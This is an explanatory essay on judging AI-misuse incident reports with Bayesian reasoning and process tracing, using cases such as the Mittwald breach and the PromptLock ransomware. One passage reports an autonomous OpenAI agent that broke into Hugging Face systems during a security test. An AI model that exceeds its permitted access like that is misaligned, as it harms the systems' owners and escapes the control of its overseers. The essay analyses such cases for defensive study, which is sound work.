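# How much a single documented incident should change AI misuse threat models

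## What is a threat model, and which parts of it can one incident change?

An incident report is a published account of one case in which someone used, or reportedly used, an AI system to cause or attempt harm. A threat model is a set of claims about who could misuse AI, what steps they would take, how much the AI would help them, how often this would happen and what damage it would do. Companies and governments use threat models to decide what to defend and what to restrict, and incident reports are some of their only evidence from outside the laboratory. But most of a threat model is about many cases, including ones nobody has noticed, and a report describes only one.

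On 7 November 2026, for example, the German web host Mittwald disclosed that an intruder had gone undetected on its systems for eight days and had compromised 56 customer projects. The intruder got in through a server that lets customers connect AI assistants to their hosting accounts. Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, thought the intruder had also used AI, because some steps that would take a person much longer were only seconds apart. Martin (2026) noted in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that the company offered no other evidence of AI. Ordinary scripts also work faster than a person, and when Martin asked how the company could tell the two apart, it did not immediately respond. Mittwald had promised a detailed account for the following week, but it had not appeared by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026).

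Nobody disputes the break-in, but it is unclear what part the AI played, so it is also unclear how far the incident should change anyone's view of AI misuse. Even if Meyer is right, the case doesn't show how many other web hosts the same intruder has broken into.

Victims such as Mittwald are only one of several groups that publish accounts of incidents. AI providers report abuse they find on their own platforms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did so in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and warned that its cases "aren't typical misuse". Security firms describe intrusions they have investigated. *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), from The Hacker News, covers one such account, of an attack on an internet provider. Governments and journalists also publish accounts, and databases collect the results. *AI Hacking Incidents*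 (2026) lists 289 reported attacks since January 2023, grades 146 of them as confirmed, and cautions that its counts show "what got noticed and written up".

### The parts of a threat model

The definition above has five parts: the actor, the route to harm, the uplift, the frequency and the damage. Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieved with AI and what the same attacker would have achieved without it.

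Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, put numbers on these parts for nine kinds of cyberattack. Each of their models has four quantities. The chance of success comes from splitting the attack into steps and estimating each one. In simplified form, the four combine like this:

expected yearly damage = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

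Suppose, for illustration, that 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim €50,000. That gives 20 successes and €1 million of damage a year. Now suppose AI lets each group make 20 attempts a year and raises the success rate to 3%. There are now 60 successes and €3 million of damage, so the uplift across all the groups is €2 million a year. Measuring uplift requires both calculations, which is why Murray and colleagues begin from a baseline with little or no AI.

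They use ranges where this example has single figures, and they advise against using their exact results for decisions yet. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would change each quantity in one of the models, and their estimates varied far more for the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chances of success. Part of the gap may arise because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a count of attackers can take almost any value. A single incident provides the least evidence about two of the quantities on which the experts differed most, the number of attackers and how often they try.

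The Mittwald case fills in little of this list. It supplies one figure for damage (56 projects) and part of a route. The actor and the uplift are unknown, and the case gives no information about frequency.

### Five claims that a report may bear on

A reader might draw conclusions about five things from an incident report: whether a kind of misuse is possible, how attackers do it, how much AI helped, how often it happens, and whether it is growing. These conclusions need different evidence, but people often conflate them.

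A single incident can easily settle whether an attack is possible. If an AI agent has broken into a web host once, then AI agents can break into web hosts, and no number of failed attempts elsewhere will change that. The conclusion depends entirely on whether the account of the incident is true.

A true case also shows that one method works, but not that other attackers use it or that the next attacker will.

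It is harder to establish how much AI helped, because that requires a comparison with the same attack without AI, which never took place. Anthropic looks for uplift in speed, scale and depth, and the answer can depend on which of these is measured. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November 2026 that the AI attack tools it was seeing gave the typical attacker no new capability. In the same post, it said the tools worked faster than human attackers and were cheap to run at scale, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. An incident involving one of these tools could therefore count as large uplift in speed but no uplift in what the attacker was able to do.

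Estimating frequency requires a denominator, the total that a count is compared with. In November 2026 Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed the country's first five attacks by AI agents, four of them successful, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The agency knew only of attacks that somebody had noticed and reported, so these figures don't establish an 80% success rate. An agent that tried a thousand companies and failed each time may never have been reported. The agency also said that the number of AI attack tools freely available online had nearly doubled since October, but the number of tools could double without any increase in victims.

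Showing that attacks are increasing requires at least two counts made in the same way at different times. At the start of November 2026, British officials warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents and pointed to a surge in newly found software flaws, though experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks that exploited them (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. An agency that hears from organisations in many sectors is at least in a position to make such a claim, but a single victim such as Mittwald is not.

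### Bayes' rule and the weight of evidence

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence should produce. In its odds form it compares two rival hypotheses:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of one hypothesis against a rival before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

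Meyer's evidence is that only seconds passed between the intruder's steps, which could mean the intruder used AI or ordinary scripts. The probabilities here are invented for illustration. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% probability of AI, or odds of 1 to 4. If such speed would appear in 90% of AI-run intrusions and 60% of scripted ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 4, which raises the probability of AI to about 27%.

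That is a small change for evidence that sounds so striking, because the size of the change depends on which rival hypothesis is considered. Meyer compared the intruder with a person working by hand. If only 1% of such people could move that fast, the ratio against that hypothesis is 90, and Meyer is right to reject it. But rejecting it does not rule out the scripts. The political scientist Tasha Fairfield and the physicist Andrew Charman make the general point in *Social Inquiry and Bayesian Inference* (2022) that evidence consistent with a hypothesis does not necessarily support it, because a rival may make the same evidence just as likely.

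In an earlier article on process tracing, the practice of testing rival explanations of one case against detailed evidence from inside it, Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, recommend measuring the weight of evidence in decibels, as engineers measure sound:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, a ratio of 100 is 20, and a ratio of 1 (evidence that is equally likely either way) is zero. To combine pieces of evidence, one can add their decibels instead of multiplying their ratios, provided that one judges each new piece in light of those already counted. For a rough sense of scale, the smallest change in loudness that people notice is about 3 decibels, and Fairfield and Charman suggest treating roughly 30 decibels of evidence, a ratio of 1,000, as decisive.

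With the invented figures, the Mittwald intruder's speed counts as 1.8 decibels of evidence against the scripts and 19.5 decibels against the person working by hand. Investigators might instead have recovered the intruder's instructions to an AI model. If that find were 1,000 times more probable with AI use than without it, the same reader's odds that the intruder used AI would rise from 1:4 to 250:1.

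Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that numbers of this kind involve "a substantial dose of arbitrariness", but they think the numbers help two people who disagree find out where they disagree. An analyst can also publish only the likelihood ratio and let readers supply their own prior odds. This suits incident reports because their readers start with such different expectations.

The same arithmetic shows why one case can prove that AI-run break-ins are possible but barely change estimates of their frequency. If they were impossible, the probability of a true case would be zero, so a true case rules out that hypothesis. Now compare the hypotheses that there are 100 such break-ins a year and that there are 1,000, and suppose each break-in independently has a 1 in 20 chance of appearing in a published report. The chance of at least one report is 99.4% with 100 break-ins a year and almost 100%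 with 1,000. The ratio is about 1.006, or 0.03 decibels, so a reader who learns only that a report exists has almost no reason to prefer either figure.

The exception is when the rival hypothesis is a very low rate. If there were one break-in a year, the chance of a report would be only 5%, so the existence of one favours the figure of 100 by a ratio of about 20, or 13 decibels. A first report can therefore greatly weaken the belief that something almost never happens. After that, estimating the frequency requires counting reports. Under these assumptions, 100 break-ins would produce about five reports a year and 1,000 would produce about fifty, so a reader who counted them could easily tell the two rates apart.

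### Plausibility, performance and observed use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sets out where incident reports fit among other evidence about misuse. It divides the task of assessing how likely people are to use a given AI system for a given malicious purpose into three stages.

Plausibility is whether the system can do a task even once. Researchers mostly test this by red-teaming, which means playing the part of an attacker. Performance is how well the system does the task: how reliably, at what cost, and with what advantage over the tools people already have. Goldstein and Sastry illustrate the difference with a 2023 exercise in which students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The result attracted policymakers' attention, but nobody had checked whether the students could have done as well with a search engine. Later studies that did measure uplift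 had less clear-cut results.

Observed use covers whether the misuse happens in the real world, and incident reports belong in this part of the threat model. Goldstein and Sastry divide it into application, actor and frequency. Analysts often guess the first two wrong. In the 1980s, they write, US government analysts feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. One good case can correct a mistake about application or actor, but not one about frequency. Frequency matters because, in their example, a single terrorist who asks a model once how to make a chemical weapon is a very different risk from dozens of groups that ask routinely.

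A real incident also removes doubt about whether a misuse is plausible, at least for that system and that use. When a red team fails to get a dangerous result out of a model, the doubt remains, because the model may be incapable of it or the team may not have found the right approach. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They leave open whether the evidence from an incident carries over to other systems or to future attackers.

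They accept that observed use suffers from selection effects, since people who misuse AI try to hide it and the cases that are discovered may differ from the rest. They still hold that it can "update priors for what should be tested" at the other two stages. This is less demanding than estimating how common misuse is, and a single report can do it even when its central claim is in doubt. After Mittwald, for instance, a research team could build a copy of such a system and time how long an AI agent and an ordinary script each take to work through it. The results would replace the invented 90% and 60% above with measured figures, which would give a defensible likelihood ratio for Meyer's log entries.

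## How can evidence from inside one case show what the AI did?

Mittwald's one clue about AI was the intruder's speed, which was strong evidence against a person working by hand but almost none against a script. Process tracing makes this kind of comparison systematic. An analyst lists the possible explanations for a case, works out what traces each would have left, looks for those traces, and then asks which explanation made the findings most probable. Political scientists use it to study single events that can't be repeated, such as a revolution or the passing of a law.

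The weight of a clue depends on the rival explanation it is compared against, so each rival has to be specific. Fairfield and Charman imagine that police find a suspect's glove at the scene of a murder. The glove is weak evidence against the suspect if the only other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it, but strong evidence if the only other is a stranger. Nobody can say how probable the glove would be if the suspect were "not guilty", because that covers both situations. "AI did not run the attack" is too vague in the same way, since it covers both a skilled person with an AI assistant and a script from 2015.

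Mahoney (2012) observes in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* that, in practice, the clue often comes before the hypothesis. A defender may notice something odd in the logs and only then wonder whether AI was involved. This is fine if the defender goes back and asks what else could have produced the oddity. If the analyst thinks of a new explanation halfway through, Fairfield and Charman recommend reassigning the prior probabilities and starting again.

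### Four kinds of test

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted clues by whether they must be there if the hypothesis is true, and whether finding them is enough to establish it. This gives four kinds of test. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) illustrates them with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, dies of a blow to the head.

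A **straw in the wind** is evidence that is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish a hypothesis. Straker was carrying a bill for an expensive dress that his wife knew nothing about. This suggests an affair and money trouble but doesn't prove either.

A **hoop test** checks for evidence that must be there if a hypothesis is true, but finding it doesn't prove the hypothesis. The prime suspect, Fitzroy Simpson, carried a heavy stick that could have been the murder weapon. Without it he would have been hard to suspect, but plenty of innocent people carry heavy sticks.

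**Smoking-gun** evidence is enough to confirm a hypothesis, but a hypothesis can be true without it. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", somebody drugs the stable boy with opium hidden in curried mutton. Only Straker's household could have arranged for the curry, so the plot began there. If the boy had eaten something else, the household might still have been guilty.

Passing a **doubly decisive** test is both necessary and sufficient for accepting an explanation. Single clues this strong are rare, but Collier shows Holmes combining weaker ones to the same effect. Holmes rules out Simpson because he could not have arranged the curry, and suicide because Straker could not have struck such a blow himself, which leaves the horse. The direct evidence against the horse is mostly straws in the wind, so the argument depends on having a complete list of suspects.

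Each test also corresponds to a pair of probabilities, the two that make up a likelihood ratio. The figures here are invented for illustration.

| Test | Chance of clue if true | Chance of clue if false | Likelihood ratio if found | Likelihood ratio if not found | A 50% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 60% or 40% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 66% or 9% |
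| Smoking gun | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.71 | 94% or 42% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 47.5 | 0.05 | 98% or 5% |

For the hoop test, finding the clue multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, and failing to find it multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. A hoop test therefore changes the odds more when the clue is missing, unlike a smoking gun, which changes them more when the clue is found.

### Why the four tests are one scale

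The rows of the table differ only in two numbers, each of which can take any value between 0 and 1, so there is no sharp boundary between the tests. For example, if the probability of finding the hoop clue when the hypothesis is false fell gradually from 0.5 to 0.02, the hoop test would gradually become the doubly decisive test.

Mahoney makes much the same point without the arithmetic, by asking how hard a hoop test is to pass. One example comes from the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen, who argued that women had unusually high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If so, women there should be able to read and live fairly long lives, and they did. Few Indian states passed that test, so Kerala's result gave the claim real support. The same result would have meant little in a rich country, where nearly every region would have passed.

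A clue's category also depends on the analyst's background beliefs. Straker was carrying a delicate surgical knife when he died. According to Collier, the knife is a smoking gun for a plan to injure the horse if such knives are extraordinarily rare, but a straw in the wind if they are only somewhat unusual.

Fairfield and Charman argue for dropping the categories altogether because confirmation is always a matter of degree. In one published example of a "smoking gun", the evidence has a probability of 0.2 under one hypothesis and 0.05 under the other. The likelihood ratio is 4, or about 6 decibels, far below the 30 they regard as decisive. Even the smoking gun in the table is worth only 12 decibels. The names still help in deciding what to look for, since it is easier to ask what evidence would have to be there than to estimate a likelihood ratio, but calling evidence a smoking gun doesn't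 show readers how strong it is.

Weak clues can also add up. About seven straws with a ratio of 1.5 each would together match the smoking gun's 15, if each adds new information.

### An invented intrusion

Suppose that one night an intruder copies the customer database of a haulage firm. There are three explanations of what AI had to do with it:

- **AI ran it.** An AI agent chose most of the steps.
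- **AI helped.** A skilled person chose most of the steps, and used AI for some of the work on at least one step that the intrusion needed.
- **AI was incidental.** The attacker used no AI on any step that the intrusion needed, though perhaps for something else, such as translating the ransom note.

Investigators find five clues. The table gives an invented probability for each clue under each explanation.

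| Clue | AI ran it | AI helped | AI was incidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only seconds apart | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Tidy, AI-style comments in the malware | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A boast that AI "did everything" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A file of forty programming questions to a chatbot | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| No requests in the provider's logs during the intrusion | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Like the Mittwald clue, speed cannot show whether AI helped or was incidental, because the attacker could be running scripts in either case.

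The comments in the malware are some evidence that AI wrote part of the code, though they could also come from a careful human programmer or from code that the attacker copied. They are no evidence of whether an AI agent or a person directed the attack, because an agent and a person using a chatbot would both leave them. This evidence will probably get weaker as more ordinary software contains AI-written code, because such comments will then be less surprising in attacks where AI played no part.

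The boast needs more care because it is testimony, which Fairfield and Charman advise treating as "this source said X" and not as X itself. They imagine a presidential adviser who says that Congress passed a pension reform because the president had won over the public. If the real reason was bribery, the adviser might well tell the same story. An attacker who wants to sell a hacking tool also has a reason to credit AI with everything, so the boast is only slightly more likely if it is true than if it is false.

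If the three explanations start out equally probable, these three clues put "AI ran it" at 64%, "AI helped" at 29% and "AI was incidental" at 7%. A firm that published at this point might well call the case an AI attack.

The investigators then get into a server that the attacker had rented and find the forty questions, each about an error in one program. A working programmer would ask questions like these, so they favour "AI helped" over "AI ran it" by 8 to 1. The contents of recovered prompts matter much more than their existence. A standing instruction to break in, keep going and report back would have favoured "AI ran it" instead.

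Finally, the AI provider finds the attacker's account, and its logs contain the same forty questions. These add almost no evidence, because anyone who had seen the file would expect to find them there under any of the three explanations. Fairfield and Charman admit that this kind of overlap between clues can be extremely hard to judge. The logs do add one new fact, which is that the account made no requests during the night of the intrusion. An agent would have needed the model constantly, but the attacker could have run the agent from another account or on private hardware. The 0.1 in the table allows for that.

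Given all five clues, the probability of "AI helped" is 93%, and the other two explanations are each just under 4%. The logs could have reversed this result if they had shown requests every few seconds through the night, each carrying output from the firm's own machines. That pattern would have been close to a doubly decisive test for "AI ran it". Anthropic drew on its own records of account activity to describe GTG-1002, the group behind the espionage campaign it reported in November 2025, but outsiders can seldom inspect such records.

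### When missing evidence counts

In "Silver Blaze", the dog in the stable did not bark at a visitor in the night. Dogs tend to bark at strangers, so the visitor was probably someone the dog knew. Collier counts this as a straw in the wind, presumably because a dog can sleep through a stranger's visit.

Mahoney gives a general rule. If an event would have to leave a certain trace, and the trace is definitely not there, the event did not happen. The difficulty lies in "definitely". An investigator usually knows only that a search found nothing, and how much this counts depends on the search:

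chance of finding nothing if AI was used = 1 − (chance that AI use leaves a trace × chance that the search finds it)

Suppose AI use leaves a trace 95% of the time, and a search never finds a false trace when no AI was used. Without AI, the search is then certain to find nothing, so the result of the formula is also the likelihood ratio. If the search would find 90% of traces, the ratio is 1 − (0.95 × 0.9) = 0.145, and finding nothing cuts the odds of AI use to about a seventh of what they were. If it would find 10% of traces, the ratio is 0.905, and finding nothing barely changes the odds.

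Mittwald's lack of further evidence is closer to the result of the weak search. The company could examine its own machines, but any model the intruder used would most likely have run elsewhere. Mittwald has also yet to publish its full account, so it may have found more than it has disclosed. An AI provider that searched every account and found no sign of the intruder would have stronger evidence, but only about its own models.

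Missing evidence also counts for more when the trace is normally common. Drèze and Sen had no good data on how much people in Kerala ate, but they did have good data on severe undernutrition, which would have been a smoking gun for low food intake. They found comparatively little of it. Failing to find a smoking gun usually proves little, but severe undernutrition was widespread elsewhere in India, so it would probably have shown up in Kerala too if food intake there had been low. Mahoney reports that its absence counted quite heavily.

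"We found no sign of AI" means little in an incident report unless the investigators also explain where they looked and what they would have seen there if an attacker had used AI.

### How far to trust the numbers

It's easy to be suspicious of the 93%, and the political scientist Sherry Zaks has doubts about the whole method. Zaks (2020) concluded in *Updating Bayesian(s)* that Bayesian process tracing in its current state "introduces more bias than it corrects for".

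Critics have long objected that Bayes' rule can divide 100% among rival explanations only if exactly one of them is true, while real causes often work together. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, replied that this confuses causes with hypotheses. Two people may both have taken part in a murder, but "only Adam", "only Bertrand" and "Adam and Bertrand together" are still three hypotheses, and no two can be true at once. Bennett and colleagues add that Bayes' rule holds universally, since it rearranges the ordinary rule for multiplying probabilities.

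This answer seems right, and the three explanations of the haulage intrusion use its method. Zaks accepted that it cleared up some confusion, but still wanted to know how many combinations an analyst must list and how to tell when the list is complete. There is no general answer. For example, "AI helped" covers both an attacker who asked one question and one who needed AI for almost everything. An analyst who cares about the difference has to split it into two hypotheses and find new numbers for both.

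Zaks also tried the method on the murder. There were three clues: a witness saw Adam's car near the scene, a receipt showed that Bertrand was at a distant restaurant half an hour before the victim was found dead, and Bertrand had left a voicemail asking the victim to bring some papers to an office near the scene. Starting from equal priors and fairly cautious likelihoods, Zaks calculated a 92% probability that Bertrand had lured the victim there for Adam to kill. Yet nothing connected the two men to each other, or either of them to the killing itself.

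That certainty came from the voicemail and the equal priors. In Zaks's figures, the car and the receipt were as probable if Adam had acted alone as if there had been a conspiracy, so neither could favour the conspiracy over Adam alone. The voicemail had a probability of 0.6 under the conspiracy and 0.05 under Adam alone. The equal priors gave an elaborate conspiracy the same starting chance as a lone killer. If the conspiracy had started out a tenth as probable as either man acting alone, its final probability would have been 54%.

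So explicit numbers make it possible to find the weak point, as Fairfield and Charman claim, but a reader who saw only the 92% would not know there was one. The haulage case has the same problem. Suppose the attacker ran an agent on private hardware and kept a chatbot open for programming questions. Someone who found that fairly plausible might raise the chance of the question file under "AI ran it" from 0.05 to 0.2, and the chance of the silent logs from 0.1 to 0.4. Those two changes lower "AI helped" from 93% to 59% and raise "AI ran it" from 4% to 38%.

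Fairfield and Charman had conceded much of this before Zaks wrote. They warn that numbers may "simply disguise that ambiguity with false precision", and that small changes can swing the result when the evidence pulls in different directions, as it does here. The method is also slow. Their full analysis of one Chilean tax reform was longer than the original article, which covered that reform and three other cases.

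Testing several sets of numbers is a partial remedy. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) analyses the Chilean case from three sets of priors, including those of an imaginary sceptic who gives the favoured explanation a probability of 0.0003%. An analyst can vary the likelihoods in the same way and see which conclusions hold. In the haulage case, "AI helped" remains the best explanation under both sets of guesses, and that ranking deserves more trust than either percentage. Zaks's objection to false precision therefore still applies to publishing a single final figure, but it is much weaker against stating the rival explanations and asking how probable each clue would be under each one.

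### From use to uplift

Even if the haulage attacker used AI on a step that the intrusion needed, the attacker might have managed that step without it. Mahoney separates showing that an event happened from showing that it caused a later one, and prompts and logs mostly show that an event happened. The forty questions are strong evidence that the attacker used AI, but they may be no evidence of uplift, because an expert saving an afternoon and a struggling beginner could both have asked them.

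To test for uplift, the analyst needs to consider a different rival explanation, that the attacker would have succeeded without the AI. The Chilean case has a similar rival. In 2005 the right-wing opposition voted to end a tax break for wealthy shareholders after the president publicly challenged it to do so during an election campaign in which inequality was a major issue. Fairfield argues that the challenge left the opposition no choice. The rival explanation, as Fairfield and Charman put it, is that the opposition "would have accepted the 2005 reform anyway".

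Some of the best evidence came from earlier years, when the government had considered the same measure several times and always dropped it because the opposition would resist. Fairfield and Charman count this as 30 decibels of evidence against the idea that Chile's consensual institutions produced the vote, since those institutions had not changed. They count it as only 3 decibels against the idea that the opposition's rich supporters had lost interest in the tax break, because by 2005 those supporters owned fewer of the shares it covered.

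The equivalent for an intrusion would be the attacker's record before using AI. If the haulage attacker had failed to break into the firm three times and then succeeded in the first week with a chatbot, that would be strong evidence against the explanation that the attacker already had the skill, but weak evidence against the explanation that the firm had since left a new hole in its defences. The record might also be evidence against uplift. An attacker who broke into similar firms in 2021 with an early version of the same program evidently didn't need a 2026 chatbot to do it, although the chatbot may have made the work quicker.

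Investigators can also break the intrusion into steps. Mahoney points out that if a cause was necessary for a step, and that step was necessary for the outcome, then the cause was necessary for the outcome. Suppose the attacker could not have reached the database without the program that the forty questions were about, and could not have finished that program without AI. Then the intrusion depended on AI. The claim that the attacker could not have finished the program without AI is still counterfactual, but it concerns one program and one person's ability, and investigators can look for evidence on both.

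The same logic can show that the intrusion did not depend on AI. If AI was necessary for the intrusion, it must have been necessary for every step that was sufficient on its own to cause it. So if the attacker had also bought an administrator's working password that would have opened the database by itself, the intrusion did not depend on the program or on the AI that helped to write it.

None of this evidence measures the size of the uplift. Process tracing can show how and why a cause produced an effect, but it "cannot estimate the net effect of an intervention", according to *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a short guide from IIED, a development research institute. To measure the effect, researchers could give the same programming task to a group of people about as skilled as the attacker and let half of them use AI. The result would apply only to attackers of that skill. A beginner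 might gain far more from the same chatbot, or might gain less because they didn't know which forty questions to ask.

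## How far can a report be trusted when only its publisher has seen the evidence?

The investigators of the haulage intrusion could read the file of forty questions. Later readers have only the investigators' word that the file exists, came from the attacker's server and was described correctly. Most incident reports leave readers in this position. Usually only the victim, and perhaps a firm it hires, can examine the traces of an attack, and only the AI provider can see what the attacker asked its model, according to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an analysis of where evidence about AI attacks comes from.

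The reader's evidence is a company's published claim that it recovered the attacker's prompts. That claim is testimony, and it has its own likelihood ratio, separate from that of the prompts.

### The most that one report can prove

Let f be the probability that such a report would appear even if its central claim were false or badly overstated. Then:

likelihood ratio = chance of the report if the claim is true / f

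The numerator is a probability, so it is at most 1, and the ratio is at most 1/f. If f is 0.05, a single report can multiply the odds by at most 20, or about 13 decibels.

In the Mittwald example, recovering the intruder's instructions to an AI model multiplied the odds by 1,000, from 1:4 to 250:1. That calculation is right for whoever recovered the instructions. A reader who has only the company's word, and who sets f at 0.05, can raise the odds to at most 5:1, a probability of 83%.

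Describing stronger evidence adds little to a report's credibility when only the publisher has seen that evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that f, the chance of such a report appearing if its claim is false, is 0.05. This combines a 0.001 chance that the evidence itself is misleading and a 0.049 chance that the publisher has misread or exaggerated it. The report can then multiply the odds that the claim is true by at most 1/f, or 20. If the publisher describes evidence ten times stronger, the first part of f falls to 0.0001, and the ceiling rises only to 20.4. Almost all of the reader's doubt is about the publisher, and stronger evidence doesn't reduce that doubt if the reader can't see it.

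The share of other intrusions that a firm wrongly reports as AI attacks, f, is different from the share of its reports that are wrong. Suppose a firm investigates 100 intrusions, of which AI ran 20. It correctly reports those 20 as AI attacks but also wrongly reports 4 of the other 80, so f is 4/80, or 0.05, and 83% of its 24 reports are right. If the firm instead investigates 1,000 intrusions of which AI ran 10, the same f produces about 50 false reports alongside the 10 true ones. Only 17% of its reports are then right, even though the firm is just as careful. This is a reason to be more cautious about the earliest reports of a new kind of attack, when such attacks are likely to be rare, than about later ones.

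Nobody has measured f for AI incident reports, so readers have to guess it, and the guess should differ between claims in the same report. Mittwald's customers could have contradicted a false story about a break-in, so f for that claim is tiny, but they had no way to contradict Meyer's view that the intruder used AI. f also depends on the publisher's motives and on how easily an honest analyst could make the mistake.

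### When a second source adds something

If a second observer with separate access to the evidence reaches the same conclusion, the two reports' likelihood ratios multiply. Two ratios of 20 give a combined ratio of 400, or 26 decibels. A news story that repeats the first report has a ratio of 1, because the journalist would have written the same story whether the report was right or wrong.

Many sources are only partly independent of the first report. How much a second report adds depends on how likely it would be to appear if the first were wrong. If two firms examine the same malware sample, and the second would repeat the first one's mistake half the time, the second report can at most double the odds that the claim is true. Firms with separate access to the evidence can still make the same error, because an attacker who fakes the signs of AI use may fool all of them.

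In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig described an operation that it believed was the first ransomware attack driven from start to finish by a language model. Ransomware is malware that locks or steals a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment. Paganini (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, and other outlets repeated the account, using Sysdig's name for the operator. But WatchGuard, another security firm, says in its catalogue entry *Ransomware* that most of what is known about the case comes from Sysdig's own research. The retellings therefore don't independently confirm Sysdig's account.

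A journalist can learn more by asking the publisher new questions. Some coverage had described the ransomware operation as free of human oversight. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* recounts a later interview in which Sysdig's Michael Clark explained that a person had chosen the victim, set up the servers and supplied a stolen login for the victim's database. Clark did not retract anything, but readers of the earlier coverage could easily have misunderstood what the AI did.

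Another incident that month comes closer to having two observers. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its systems, and Moyo (2026), in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*, traced the breach to a security test. The agent was OpenAI's, so OpenAI could examine the agent while Hugging Face could examine its own servers. OpenAI also had little to gain from falsely saying that its agent had hacked another company. Few misuse cases have witnesses this well placed, though this incident was a test that went wrong rather than an attacker misusing AI.

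Two observers may also see different parts of an incident. A victim can confirm the damage but usually not the prompts, and an AI provider can confirm the prompts but often not the damage, so the weights of their reports multiply only for claims that both can check. Google can sometimes confirm both, because it compares the logs of its Gemini models with forensic evidence from real intrusions. This makes its analysts less likely to be mistaken, which lowers f, but everyone else still has only one company's report.

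### What a database means by "confirmed"

Databases of incidents seem to offer a way round the problem, since somebody has already sorted the reports by quality. *AI Hacking Incidents* is the work of Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI. Its 289 cases, up to 17 November 2026, have three grades:

| Grade | What earns it | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI, with evidence such as provider logs, recovered prompts or malware that calls an AI model | 146 |
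| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as AI-style code | 110 |
| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or an attacker's own claim | 33 |

In the haulage case, the boast alone would make the case "suspected", the tidy comments in the malware would make it "strong", and the forty questions would make it "confirmed".

These are sensible grades for how directly the publisher observed the AI, but they don't require anyone else to have checked. Only 57 of the 289 cases have two or more independent publishers; 201 have one, and 31 are known only through an incident database. Even if all 57 were among the 146 confirmed cases, the other 89 would lack a second independent publisher. For a reader, the ceiling applies in full to those 89. Even two independent publishers may have relied on the same sample or logs.

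"Confirmed" also refers only to the use of AI. The database separately records how much of each attack the AI carried out, and in 197 of the 289 cases the AI only assisted a person.

The yearly totals are 5 cases in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out part of the attack itself in none of the 2024 cases, 13 (16%) of the 2025 cases and 79 (45%) of the 2026 cases. According to the site, these figures count only what people noticed and wrote up, so they don't measure the growth of AI hacking itself. The total number of reports is also slightly uncertain. The yearly figures add up to 289, but a day later Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, gave a total of 286 and expected the database to contain some errors and omissions.

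### Two claims that came undone

In August 2025 the Slovak security firm ESET (2025) announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program used a freely available OpenAI model to write malicious scripts as it ran. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning. Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) reported that ESET had not seen PromptLock in any actual attack and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. Not all coverage kept these cautions. *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers* (Witts, 2025) said PromptLock was discovered "in the wild", security jargon for real-world use.

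Md Raz, a doctoral candidate, and colleagues at New York University built PromptLock for *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), a study of whether a language model could carry out a whole ransomware attack under controlled conditions. They uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal during testing, and ESET found it there without knowing its origin, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The prototype doesn't work outside a laboratory, according to *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, from the university's engineering school, NYU Tandon.

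The researchers contacted ESET, which published a correction on 3 September, a week after its press release. According to NYU Tandon's own account, *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned the ransomware's origin within two days. ESET still claimed to have found the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

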